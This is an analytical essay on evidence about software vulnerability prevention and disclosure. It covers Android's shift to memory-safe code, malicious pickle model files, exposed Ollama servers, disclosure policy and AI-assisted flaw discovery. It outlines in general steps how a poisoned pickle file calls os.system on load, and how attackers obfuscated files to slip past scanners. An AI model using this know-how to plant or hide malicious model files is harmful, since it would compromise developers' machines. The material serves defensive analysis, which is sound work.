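Android could keep its old code because code tends to get safer with age, as people find and fix its flaws. If a flaw survives for *L* years on average, the share of flaws remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*). Google's simulation of a large project used an average of 2.5 years. After five years, about 13.5% (e^(−2)) of the original flaws would remain, so new code would have 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Data on open-source projects from Alexopoulos and colleagues gave a smaller ratio of 3.4. Either way, most flaws are in new code, where a change of language prevents them.

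But old flaws disappear only if someone keeps fixing them. Android's results therefore show that searching for individual flaws achieves more when developers stop adding new flaws of the same kind, not that prevention can replace the search.

Some flaws also survive for years. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the worst of the 216 flaws fixed that November was a memory-safety flaw in C++ code that creates preview images. The component dates to 2017. About 44% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes, so a patch can't protect those that have the flaw, whereas avoiding it during development would have.

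### How much credit do the languages deserve?

During the same years, Google also introduced Scudo, a memory manager that makes many memory flaws harder to exploit, added tools that detect memory errors, and did more fuzzing. Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation, but argued that these measures could not explain the whole fall because other projects had adopted them without a similar change. More fuzzing should also have increased the number of flaws found, at least for a while.

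Comparing languages within Android gives stronger evidence. By late 2025, Android contained about five million lines of Rust, and developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in it, before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The comparison is imperfect because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code, but even with 49 more undiscovered flaws, Rust's rate would be about 1% of the C and C++ rate.

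The Rust flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images. According to Vander Stoep, Scudo made the flaw impossible to exploit and turned it into a visible crash, which helped developers identify it. Other protections were therefore still useful after the switch to Rust.

CISA encourages similar work through its secure-by-design pledge, a voluntary commitment that software companies began signing in 2024. The number of signatures measures only companies' intentions. A fair assessment would compare how flaws in signatories' products changed after they signed with how flaws changed over the same period at similar companies that didn't sign.

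The size of Android's improvement doesn't carry over to generative AI, because developers write much AI software in Python, which already prevents most memory errors. Python doesn't prevent path traversal or a careless call to `eval`, so AI developers need to find the equivalent change for their own common mistakes, and model files offer a good example.

### How a model file can run code

A trained model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. Many developers save them with pickle, Python's built-in system for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. These instructions can import and call almost any Python function.

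Suppose the developer of the hypothetical email assistant downloads a small model for sorting mail. An attacker could have added a few instructions to its file:

1. One instruction imports `os.system`, a function that runs commands on the computer.
2. Another supplies the command, such as one that sends the server's passwords to the attacker.
3. A third calls the function with that command.
4. The remaining instructions build the model as usual.

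The command runs while the file loads, with all the permissions of the program loading it. The mail sorter may then work normally, giving the developer no reason to suspect anything. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden command deletes the user's files.

Security specialists have warned about pickle since at least 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have since found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the user's computer. These files were real malware, but their presence on a public site doesn't show how many people loaded them.

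### A format with no instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file begins with a header of up to 100 megabytes that describes each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program reads the description and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put the command from the example.

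The drawback of this protection is that safetensors can't store the arbitrary Python objects that pickle can, so the user needs separate code to build the model and load the weights into it. That code can be dangerous too. In the ChromaDB flaw, the server ran code that came with a model, and storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented this.

Three studies measured how common the unsafe formats were on Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found them in 59% of 22,834 model files, but it also counted formats other than pickle as unsafe. Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

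The difference between 44.9% and 9.3% overstates how quickly people abandoned pickle, because Kellas and colleagues included repositories of every age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. Kellas's team also relied on file names, and Qin's team found that hundreds of files with suspicious names didn't need pickle. Still, the low share among new models suggests that safetensors, now the default format on Hugging Face, has reduced developers' dependence on pickle.

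Old pickle files remain a problem because people who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it. In March 2025, repositories containing both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Well-known companies also still publish pickle files. The most popular one in Qin and colleagues' sample belonged to OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads. None of these studies counted successful attacks before and after the switch to safetensors, so they show how widely the safer format has spread, but not whether it has reduced successful attacks.

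### Searching for malicious files

People who still need pickle can scan a file before loading it. Most scanners check the names of the functions that a file imports against lists of safe or dangerous ones. It is hard to identify malware this way because legitimate models sometimes use the same functions. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Another scanner, Fickling, flagged almost all 706.

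Attackers can also hide what a file does. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. Qin and colleagues created files that first changed the table so that a harmless-looking number referred to `os.system`. Of three scanners, PickleScan caught these files, ModelScan missed every one, and Fickling could not scan them. None of the three could process the files in another test, which hid instructions inside packaged files.

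The team's scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without running the dangerous ones and examines how the file uses each function. It found all 92 malicious models in the team's benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the team already knew about the attacks in the benchmark when it tested DITTO. With safetensors files, no one has to predict new attacks of this kind.

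### A safe option is different from a safe format

A third approach is to keep reading pickle files but let them use only a short list of functions. PyTorch, a popular library for building and running models, does this with its `weights_only` option, which it turned on by default in version 2.6.

A safer default helps only if people can do ordinary work without disabling it, and PyTorch's restriction can block harmless files. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model the restriction would reject. Some libraries responded by switching it off. Users of one of them, the text-analysis library flair, lost PyTorch's protection unless they noticed and changed the setting back.

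The `weights_only` option has also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one that let a malicious file run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with the option turned on. The researcher Ji'an Zhou pointed out in the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), that people used the option because they knew loading files without it was unsafe. Those who had followed the usual advice were therefore exposed. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6, which also changed the default.

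A second flaw followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory while PyTorch loaded it with the option on, which might let an attacker run code. GCVE (2026) lists version 2.10 as the fix and shows that, three days after the record appeared, CISA knew of no exploitation.

The restricted loader has to follow an attacker's instructions while refusing the dangerous ones, and any mistake can become a vulnerability. A safetensors loader can also contain programming errors, but its task is much simpler. Two flaws are too few to estimate how often either approach fails, but they show why developers shouldn't treat the two approaches as equally safe.

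### Model servers without a login

Default settings matter for servers too. Ollama, a program people use to run language models on their own computers, has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts requests only from the same machine, which is a safe default. But the standard instructions for running Ollama in Docker, a system for packaging software, make it accept requests from other machines. Many tutorials also include a settings change that does the same. Unless a firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can then use the server and may be able to delete its models.

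Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, measured how many Ollama servers were reachable from the public internet. Once a day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, they tried to contact Ollama's usual port on every public IPv4 address and counted the addresses that returned a valid Ollama response. The daily count was 10,473 at the start, peaked at 16,821 in April and ended at 16,059.

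Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times the number on the last day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 from 293 days of scanning with the internet-scanning company Censys. These totals are often less useful than the daily count, because a server may be online only briefly or appear under several addresses.

Researchers also disagree on where the servers are. Xu and colleagues found that cloud and hosting companies dominated the networks with the most exposure. SentinelLABS classed 56% of the hosts it studied as on telecom networks, which include home internet providers. The location affects the remedy because a cloud company can warn its customers or block connections, while the owner of a home server may be hard to identify.

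An exposed server doesn't necessarily give a stranger full control. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested a sample of 384 Ollama services and found that 75% listed their models without a login, while 57% generated text. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the hosts it studied advertised support for tools. The owners may not have connected any tools, but a stranger could do much more damage through a server that could read files or run programs.

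### Would a different default help?

Fixing individual flaws does little for servers whose owners don't update them. Xu and colleagues looked at five known Ollama vulnerabilities and found that between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later ran an upgraded one. The true rate could be higher, because half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer and some owners may have upgraded after moving to a new address. But old versions remained common all year, and most of the improvement came from old addresses disappearing and new ones appearing with different software.

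This is a good reason to change the default for new installations. If Ollama created a password during setup, a user who later opened the server to the internet would still have some protection. Existing servers would stay exposed until their owners upgraded or replaced them, so the benefit would grow slowly, much as it did on Android.

The scans don't test this prediction, because they counted exposed servers without comparing different defaults. A direct test would measure exposure before and after a project began requiring a login, and compare the result with that of a similar project that made no change. Researchers would also need to check how many users turned the login off, as flair's developers did with PyTorch's restriction.

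Requiring a login would have stopped strangers from exploiting some of the Langflow flaws described earlier, but it would not have fixed the permission mistakes in Langflow and LiteLLM that anyone with a valid account or key could exploit.

### Flaws that no format or default removes

Permission mistakes like LiteLLM's are hard to eliminate as a class because only the developer knows who should be allowed to do what. Google found that most of the remaining flaws in Android's Java code were logic errors, which a memory-safe language doesn't prevent. A framework that refuses every request until the developer grants permission would catch a forgotten check, but not permission granted to the wrong person.

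Developers also can't remove a dangerous ability that their product needs. The email assistant's calculator doesn't need `eval`, so its developer can replace `eval` with code that accepts only numbers and arithmetic, and the attacker's program will no longer run. But a coding agent has to run programs to be useful, so its developer must keep that ability, though they can isolate the programs from passwords and private files.

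For prompt injection, the closest equivalent to safetensors is a design like CaMeL, though it still lets false information through. Jailbreaks and invented facts come from the model's ability to write free text, which most customers want to keep. A safetensors file can also hold weights deliberately trained to give harmful answers, because the format controls only what happens when the file loads.

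## Does coordinated disclosure reduce exploitation?

Safer languages and file formats prevent some flaws, but researchers keep finding others and have to decide when to publish them. Coordinated disclosure assumes that publishing after a fix leads to fewer attacks than full disclosure, which means publishing immediately. This isn't obvious, because publication has three effects that work against each other:

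- Suppliers come under pressure to fix the flaw, since their customers now know about it.
- Users can protect themselves, for example by taking a server offline.
- Attackers learn about the flaw.

A researcher who waits delays all three. Whether this prevents attacks depends on how large each effect is and whether attackers already know about the flaw.

### An example with 10,000 servers

Suppose 10,000 companies each run a server with the same flaw. If a researcher publishes the flaw immediately, attackers compromise 1% of the remaining servers each day until the supplier releases a patch ten days later. To keep the example simple, every company installs the patch that day. By then, attackers will have compromised 10,000 × (1 − 0.99^10) servers, or about 956.

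If the researcher reports the flaw privately, the supplier is under less pressure and takes 60 days to fix it. Nobody is harmed if attackers don't know about the flaw. But if a few attackers have found it themselves, they might compromise 0.2% of the intact servers a day. After 60 days they would have compromised 10,000 × (1 − 0.998^60), or about 1,132 servers.

The researcher usually can't tell whether attackers know about the vulnerability. If the probability that they do is *q*, the expected number of compromised servers under secrecy is 1,132*q*. This is less than 956 when *q* is below about 84%, so secrecy is better unless attackers are very likely to know.

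The numbers are invented, and the answer changes when they do. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change | Compromised after immediate publication | Compromised under secrecy if attackers know | Secrecy is better if the chance that they know is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 956 | 1,132 | Below 84% |
| Patch 5 days after publication | 490 | 1,132 | Below 43% |
| Patch 20 days after publication | 1,821 | 1,132 | Anything |
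| Attackers compromise 0.5% a day after publication | 489 | 1,132 | Below 43% |
| Half the owners protect their servers at once after publication | 478 | 1,132 | Below 42% |
| 30 days of secrecy | 956 | 583 | Anything |
| 90 days of secrecy | 956 | 1,649 | Below 58% |
| Attackers compromise 0.5% a day during secrecy | 956 | 2,597 | Below 37% |

Full disclosure works best when suppliers respond quickly or users can protect themselves without a patch. Ten days may be an optimistic estimate of how long a supplier takes to release one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a study of zero-days in which suppliers took a median of nine days to release a patch after someone detected an attack, but a mean of 34 days. If the patch took 34 days, immediate publication would lead to about 2,894 compromised servers, and secrecy would be better even if attackers were certain to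 know about the vulnerability.

Real owners also don't all install a patch on the first day. Suppose that after its release, attackers still compromise 1% of the exposed servers each day and owners then patch 5% of the rest. The total number of compromised servers rises to about 2,476 with immediate publication. Under secrecy it is 2,622 if attackers knew beforehand and 1,681 if they didn't. The 84% threshold stays the same, but more than half of the damage now happens after the patch under either policy. Getting owners to update faster could therefore prevent more attacks than changing the publication date.

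### Do suppliers fix published flaws sooner?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, studied how disclosure affected suppliers' patching, using data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They found that disclosure made suppliers 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner. Suppliers patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were faster than other suppliers. Suppliers were slower to respond to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts and provided a useful analysis. The journal version appeared in 2010 as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

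Even a gain as large as 29 days doesn't settle the argument in favour of full disclosure. If the supplier in the example would take 60 days in private, it would still need 31 days after publication, and attackers would compromise about 2,677 servers in that time. A disclosure deadline is meant to do more good by letting a researcher apply the same pressure without giving attackers the details.

The effect is also hard to measure because researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed the team's data, which cover 2001 to 2003. Before any adjustment, suppliers took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than those disclosed privately, possibly because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and suppliers fix those first.

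After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog's author concluded that private disclosure lengthened the wait for a patch by 35%, or 63% in a later version. However, the statistical output seems to show the opposite. The model estimates how likely a patch is to appear at any moment, so a positive coefficient means an earlier patch. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are positive, as expected if suppliers patch those sooner, and so is the average coefficient for private disclosure. The model also explained little of the variation in patching times, so the re-analysis is poor support for the original finding.

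### Do more attackers use a flaw after publication?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots to count attacks on each of 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. They collected the data during nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. When the honeypots recorded the traffic, some of the flaws were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and others had a patch.

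The researchers compared the change in attacks when a flaw became public with the change over the same period for flaws that stayed secret. This comparison removes any rise or fall that affected all flaws. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per honeypot per day, and releasing a patch for a public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 per honeypot per day.

Releasing a patch for a secret flaw added about 0.25 attacks a day, because attackers learned from the patch that the flaw existed. They can also compare the old and new code to see what changed. The first attack came an average of 16 days after the announcement when a patch was released with it, and 40 days after when there was no patch. Attackers therefore still learn from coordinated disclosure, and users who don't install the patch may be worse off than before.

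The size of these effects is much less certain than their existence. A second analysis, which allowed for fixed differences between flaws, found that publishing a flaw added only 0.11 attacks a day and that patching a public flaw added 0.17 rather than reducing them. A third, which also accounted for the time since publication and patching, found that patching a public flaw prevented about 31 attacks a day. Attackers had targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the results. The honeypots also counted attempted attacks, many of which would have failed against a patched computer.

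Mosk cites a 2012 study of zero-day attacks by Bilge and Dumitraş, which found that attacks can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Such a large increase is possible because there can be very few attacks beforehand. A rise from two attacks to 2,000, for example, is three orders of magnitude. The increase may be much smaller for an average flaw, because zero-days are flaws that attackers have already found worth using.

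### Full and limited disclosure compared

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) came closer to comparing the two policies in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They compared flaws published immediately with flaws first reported privately to a software or security supplier. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, which watch a company's network for traffic that matches known attacks.

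Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms. It also raised the risk of a first attack on any given day after the report. But the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the researchers suggest that full disclosure led users to protect themselves earlier, so attackers gave up and turned to other flaws. They say their results don't necessarily favour limited disclosure.

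The same number of attacks can still do different amounts of damage. In the first days after publication, few users have a patch, so an attack is more likely to succeed than it would be a month later. Full disclosure moved attacks into that period and spread them across more firms, which suggests more successful break-ins, though the alerts can't confirm this. Because the attacks ended earlier, the researchers inferred that users had protected themselves, but they didn't observe this directly. Attackers might have stopped for other reasons, such as having already compromised the easiest targets.

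### Paying people to report privately

Researchers may be more willing to report a flaw privately if someone pays them. In the 2000s, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative began buying flaws from researchers. Both passed the details to the software supplier and protected their own subscribers in the meantime.

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) used a mathematical model to show that an unregulated market for vulnerabilities could leave society worse off. A company that sells protection against flaws has a reason to leak their details, because its service is worth more when non-subscribers are in danger. Attackers could also learn about a flaw by studying the detection rules (signatures) that the company sends to its subscribers.

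*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) tested what happened in practice, also using about 2.4 billion intrusion alerts from 2006 and 2007. These may well be the same alerts that Mitra and Ransbotham later used, in which case the two studies don't provide independent evidence. In the 2008 study, attackers had exploited 153 (12%) of the 1,252 flaws that could be matched with alerts.

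The researchers compared flaws sold to the two companies with other flaws, and adjusted for differences such as complexity and the type of damage:

| Outcome | Flaws sold through a market, compared with others | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited at any time in the study | No clear difference | 153 exploited flaws |
| Exploited within a month | Risk 55% lower | Weak: 74 exploited flaws |
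| Exploited within a week | Risk 73% lower | Weak: 39 exploited flaws |
| Number of alerts | About 28% fewer | Stronger: 343 flaws with daily counts |

These results suggest that the markets delayed attacks and reduced their number, but did not stop attackers from eventually using the flaws. In the abstract of the 2012 journal version, which has the same title, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey report that market disclosure also reduced the risk of exploitation. Both versions use two years of alert data, so that conclusion may depend on the method of analysis.

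The 2008 study also has a result more directly relevant to coordinated disclosure: the risk of exploitation was 52% lower when a patch was available on the day of disclosure. This fits the idea that attackers lose interest when they expect many users to have a patch. When a signature was already available, the risk was more than twice as high. Ransbotham and colleagues take this as evidence that attackers learn from signatures, but security companies may also write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use.

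Bug bounties use a similar incentive, and most of the evidence on them concerns reports and fixes. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, examined nearly 160,000 website flaws reported through Open Bug Bounty between 2015 and late 2017. The platform evaluated reports very quickly, but website owners took a long time to fix the flaws and didn't seem to get much faster with experience. A small number of participants, some using automated tools, found most of the flaws.

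Open Bug Bounty didn't pay for reports, which probably encouraged people to report many simple flaws instead of a few serious ones. Its results may therefore not apply well to a programme that pays thousands of dollars for a dangerous flaw, but they show that more reports don't automatically lead to quick repairs. Ruohonen and Allodi also warn that a company with a bounty programme might spend less on preventing flaws.

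Paid researchers also respond to competition. Project Glasswing gave large US software suppliers early access to an AI model that finds flaws. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on those suppliers' code then reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other suppliers' code. A bounty programme's results therefore depend partly on how many flaws its researchers can still find, and a drop in reports doesn't necessarily mean they have lost interest.

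### Does publishing exploit code make things worse?

A researcher can announce a flaw without publishing a working exploit. Publishing one lets users test whether they are vulnerable, but it also saves attackers the work of writing their own.

Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, studied 473 exploited flaws with the Cyentia Institute, a research company. Its report, *Responsible Exposure?*, found that attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days when exploit code came out before the patch. Attackers exploited flaws faster than companies patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* adds that companies took longer to fix flaws whose exploits came out before the patch, even after the patch was available. This contradicts the common argument that a public exploit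 makes users act more urgently.

The correlation the study found could have other explanations. Some software is hard to repair, which could delay the supplier's patch and make customers slow to install it. An exploit would then be more likely to appear before the patch, even if publishing it had no effect on users. Because every flaw in the sample had been exploited, the figures can't show whether publishing exploit code makes a flaw more likely to be exploited at all.

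Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, provide some evidence on that. They compared 49,599 recorded flaws with a list of 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. Symantec had seen attacks on 2.1% of the flaws with no known exploit code, and on 4.1% of those with code in the public collection Exploit-DB. For flaws in exploit kits, the ready-made attack software that criminals sell to each other, the share was 75.7%.

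Public code was associated with about twice the risk of exploitation, but over 95% of the flaws with public code didn't appear in Symantec's data. The doubling may have another cause, since researchers and criminals both prefer to study popular software. The much higher figure for exploit kits doesn't show that the kits caused the attacks either, because kit makers choose flaws that work and that customers want. Symantec's data also leave out attacks by individuals on particular companies, so the true shares could all be higher.

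Only 393 of the 1,277 exploited flaws had code in Exploit-DB, so withholding public exploits would not have stopped most of these attacks. Withholding exploit code could still be worthwhile when a flaw is hard to exploit and working code would save an attacker weeks.

### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

These comparisons all begin after someone has found a flaw, but some researchers have questioned whether people should look for flaws at all. According to Arora and colleagues, the security specialist Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that the drawbacks of disclosure outweighed its benefits because finding flaws did little to improve software.

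Suppose a program has 1,000 equally hidden flaws and attackers find ten a year at random. They have a 1% chance of finding any particular flaw in a year, so removing one prevents very little exploitation. But attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch, and many users won't install it promptly. In the slow-update version of the example, attackers compromised 1,681 servers after the patch, though they hadn't known about the flaw before. If nobody had reported the flaw, the expected number would have been at most 10,000*q*, where *q* is now the chance that attackers ever find it. Reporting it would therefore do more harm than good unless *q* were at least about 17%.

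Rescorla's pessimism depends partly on the assumption that a program has so many flaws that repairs hardly reduce the supply. Ozment and Schechter disputed this in 2006 with a study of the operating system OpenBSD, which found that people reported fewer of the oldest flaws over time. Google's more recent argument about Android also relies on old code becoming safer as people fix it. Rescorla's pessimism may still apply to a young project that adds new flaws as quickly as people find the old ones.

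The other assumption is that attackers and researchers search independently and at random. But they often use the same tools and look at the same popular products, which makes them more likely to find the same flaws. A published flaw can also lead people to others like it, as happened with Langflow.

Mosk's data give a rough minimum for how often attackers know about a flaw before it is disclosed. Before Project Glasswing, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the participating suppliers' flaws by one month after disclosure. This figure includes flaws that were already under attack when they became public, so at most 1.4% had detected attacks before disclosure, far below the 84% threshold in the example.

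However, the true share of flaws that attackers know about could be much higher, because they may know about a flaw without using it, or use it without anyone noticing. The share also varies by type of flaw. Two people reportedly found the ChromaDB flaw within months of each other, so keeping it secret probably offered less protection than it would for a subtle flaw that takes a specialist a year to find.

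### How far does this apply to generative AI?

None of the disclosure studies described here measured the exploitation of AI flaws under different policies. The honeypot data come from 2002 and 2003, and the market data from 2006 and 2007, when companies used different software and attackers had different tools. The three effects still apply to generative AI, but their size depends on the kind of product.

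A supplier can repair a hosted application for every customer at once. In the example, this prevents the 1,681 server compromises that followed the patch, so most of Rescorla's objection no longer applies. If Microsoft is right that EchoLeak affected no customers, the months of secrecy did no harm, and the published method no longer worked on the product. The case for private reporting is therefore strongest for hosted applications, provided that the supplier acts and the attack doesn't also work on other companies' products. Customers also gain less from an early warning, because they can do little to protect themselves except stop using the service or turn off a feature.

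Each owner of a self-hosted framework such as Langflow has to install the fix themselves, so the honeypot study's lesson that a patch also informs attackers matters especially here. The attack on Langflow came within 20 hours, which left owners far less time than the averages of 16 and 40 days in that study.

Slow updates could matter even more. Xu and colleagues saw few upgrades among exposed Ollama servers. If owners in the example patched 1% of the exposed servers each day instead of 5%, attackers would eventually compromise about half of all the servers, even if the researcher kept the flaw secret until the patch was ready. For these products, automatic updates or a way to contact owners could reduce attacks more than keeping flaws secret for longer.

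Prompt injection fits the example least well when no complete repair exists. Suppose a new filter blocks 80% of attacks, cutting the share of remaining applications compromised each day from 1% to 0.2%. Attackers would still compromise about 5,184 out of 10,000 applications over a year. A researcher who waited for a complete fix might never publish, but publishing once the filter was in place would still give attackers a method that sometimes worked.

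For such a flaw, a deadline could apply to something the supplier can finish, such as removing a permission or requiring approval before the application sends data outside the company. The advisory could then list the remaining risky features for customers. Hiding the exact wording of the attack might delay unskilled attackers, but the general technique is already public, and anyone can try different sentences. Secrecy probably delays attackers less here than it does for a subtle programming error, although nobody can use the older studies to calculate how much less.

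These expectations would be hard to test by counting exploited flaws. By late August 2026, about 0.4% of the AI flaws in Google's count had entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. If one disclosure policy halved that rate to 0.2%, a study would need about 11,700 flaws under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Google's count contained only 2,076 in total. Researchers could get an answer sooner by running decoy copies of Langflow and similar programs and counting exploitation attempts before and after each announcement, though this would leave out the hosted services that most people use.

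## Does AI-assisted discovery help defenders more than attackers?

AI models that search code could change how much users gain from a private reporting period. They help defenders find flaws sooner, but attackers with similar models are more likely to find a flaw while it is still secret. Once a patch is out, a model can help attackers turn it into an exploit before users update.

### Thirteen firms with a head start

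For a few months in 2026, the firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had much better tools than other defenders. The project, which began in April, gave them Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws and write working exploits with little human help. In a US government test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

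Mosk studied the effects in a single-author preprint dated November 2026. He compared 13 firms with access, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models. The comparison covers the six months before and the six months after the launch. He assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing. Because the Chinese firms had other AI tools, the study measures the advantage of Mythos over weaker models, not the overall effect of AI.

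Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The increase included memory errors that cause a visible crash and mistakes, such as missing permission checks, that no automatic test can confirm. The firms' own staff found about 32 flaws per firm each month, up from four.

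The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change. This suggests the firms weren't just publishing old reports they had been holding back. They also fixed outside reports about as quickly as before.

The size of the increase depends on the comparison. These percentages are converted from Mosk's estimates:

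| Comparison | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| Without Google | +100% |
| Only the 27 largest or best-known Chinese firms | +90% |
| Allowing for earlier access to Anthropic's public model Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| An invented launch date one year earlier | −3% (no clear effect) |

The 63% estimate may be too low, because some firms were already using Mythos in March, before the official launch. The 40% estimate is less certain statistically and leaves out the summer, when disclosures rose most. Access probably increased disclosures, but "more than doubled" is at the higher end of these estimates.

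Mosk found no sign that the Chinese government tightened its disclosure rules after the launch, a change that would have made the other firms' increase look larger. Chinese suppliers published more of their own flaws after April, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products.

### Did attackers exploit less?

The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell at the firms with access. The next table shows the estimated fall in percentage points and the share before the launch:

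| Outcome | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | 0.92 points, from 1.42% | 0.61 points, from 1.64% (not statistically significant) |
| Exploited within three months | 0.78 points, from 1.73% (not statistically significant) | 1.24 points, from 1.89% |
| Exploited by the day of disclosure (zero-day) | 0.85 points, from 1.20% | 0.87 points, from 1.42% |

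A larger number of disclosures could explain most of this. Suppose the firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them within a month, which is 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.6%, although nobody has prevented any attacks. That fall of almost 0.8 points is close to the 0.92 in the table.

Another problem with the zero-day result is that the zero-day share falls almost automatically when models find many flaws by reading code. Suppliers often learn about a zero-day because someone catches an attack, whereas attackers usually have not yet exploited the flaws that models find this way.

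Mosk accepts that dilution explains the lower share and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The number of exploited flaws didn't clearly change. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

Even that result is imprecise. Mosk could test the number only against the 26 non-Chinese firms, because attackers had exploited too few Chinese flaws within the short periods he studied. The test therefore ends in May, two months after the launch. Given his standard errors, the change in flaws exploited within three months could have been anything from a 68% fall to a 38% rise, and the number exploited within one month could have doubled.

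The study still offers defenders some good news, as it found no rise in observed attacks to match the rise in disclosures. Published exploit code did rise roughly in line with disclosures, by about two thirds, and a standard prediction system rated the new flaws as likely to be exploited as the old ones. Mosk suggests that attacks did not keep pace because attackers have limited capacity and choose only the most useful flaws.

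If Mythos has let defenders remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk argues that six months is too short to see this, since most of the zero-days attackers used in that period were probably developed before the launch. He also can't see whether users installed the fixes. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most still undisclosed, so suppliers may be finding flaws much faster than they can repair them.

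### Exploitation across all software

Outside this group of firms, attackers did exploit more flaws in 2026. According to Help Net Security, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 new CVE records in January and 10,740 in August. It recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

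Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been seen in attacks. This share will probably rise as attackers get more time to use the newest flaws. A small share also doesn't show that users are safer, because attacks can increase while suppliers disclose even more flaws that attackers don't use.

Zero-days rose from about eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves roughly three n-days a month in 2025 and six to seven in 2026. Google says attackers may be using language models to study patches and published exploit code. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, gives a similar account in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). He says exploit code used to appear a month or two after disclosure and now appears within hours or days. Neither source compares attackers who use AI with attackers who don't, and better detection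 could explain some of the increase.

An AI agent from Hacktron discovered CVE-2026-1731, a flaw that let strangers run commands on servers with BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Within four days of disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more followed within the week. They stole data and installed malicious programs. As with Langflow, customers had very little time to install the fix. Nobody knows whether these attackers would have found the flaw themselves, so the case doesn't prove that looking for it was a mistake.

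### The PHP flaws of October 2026

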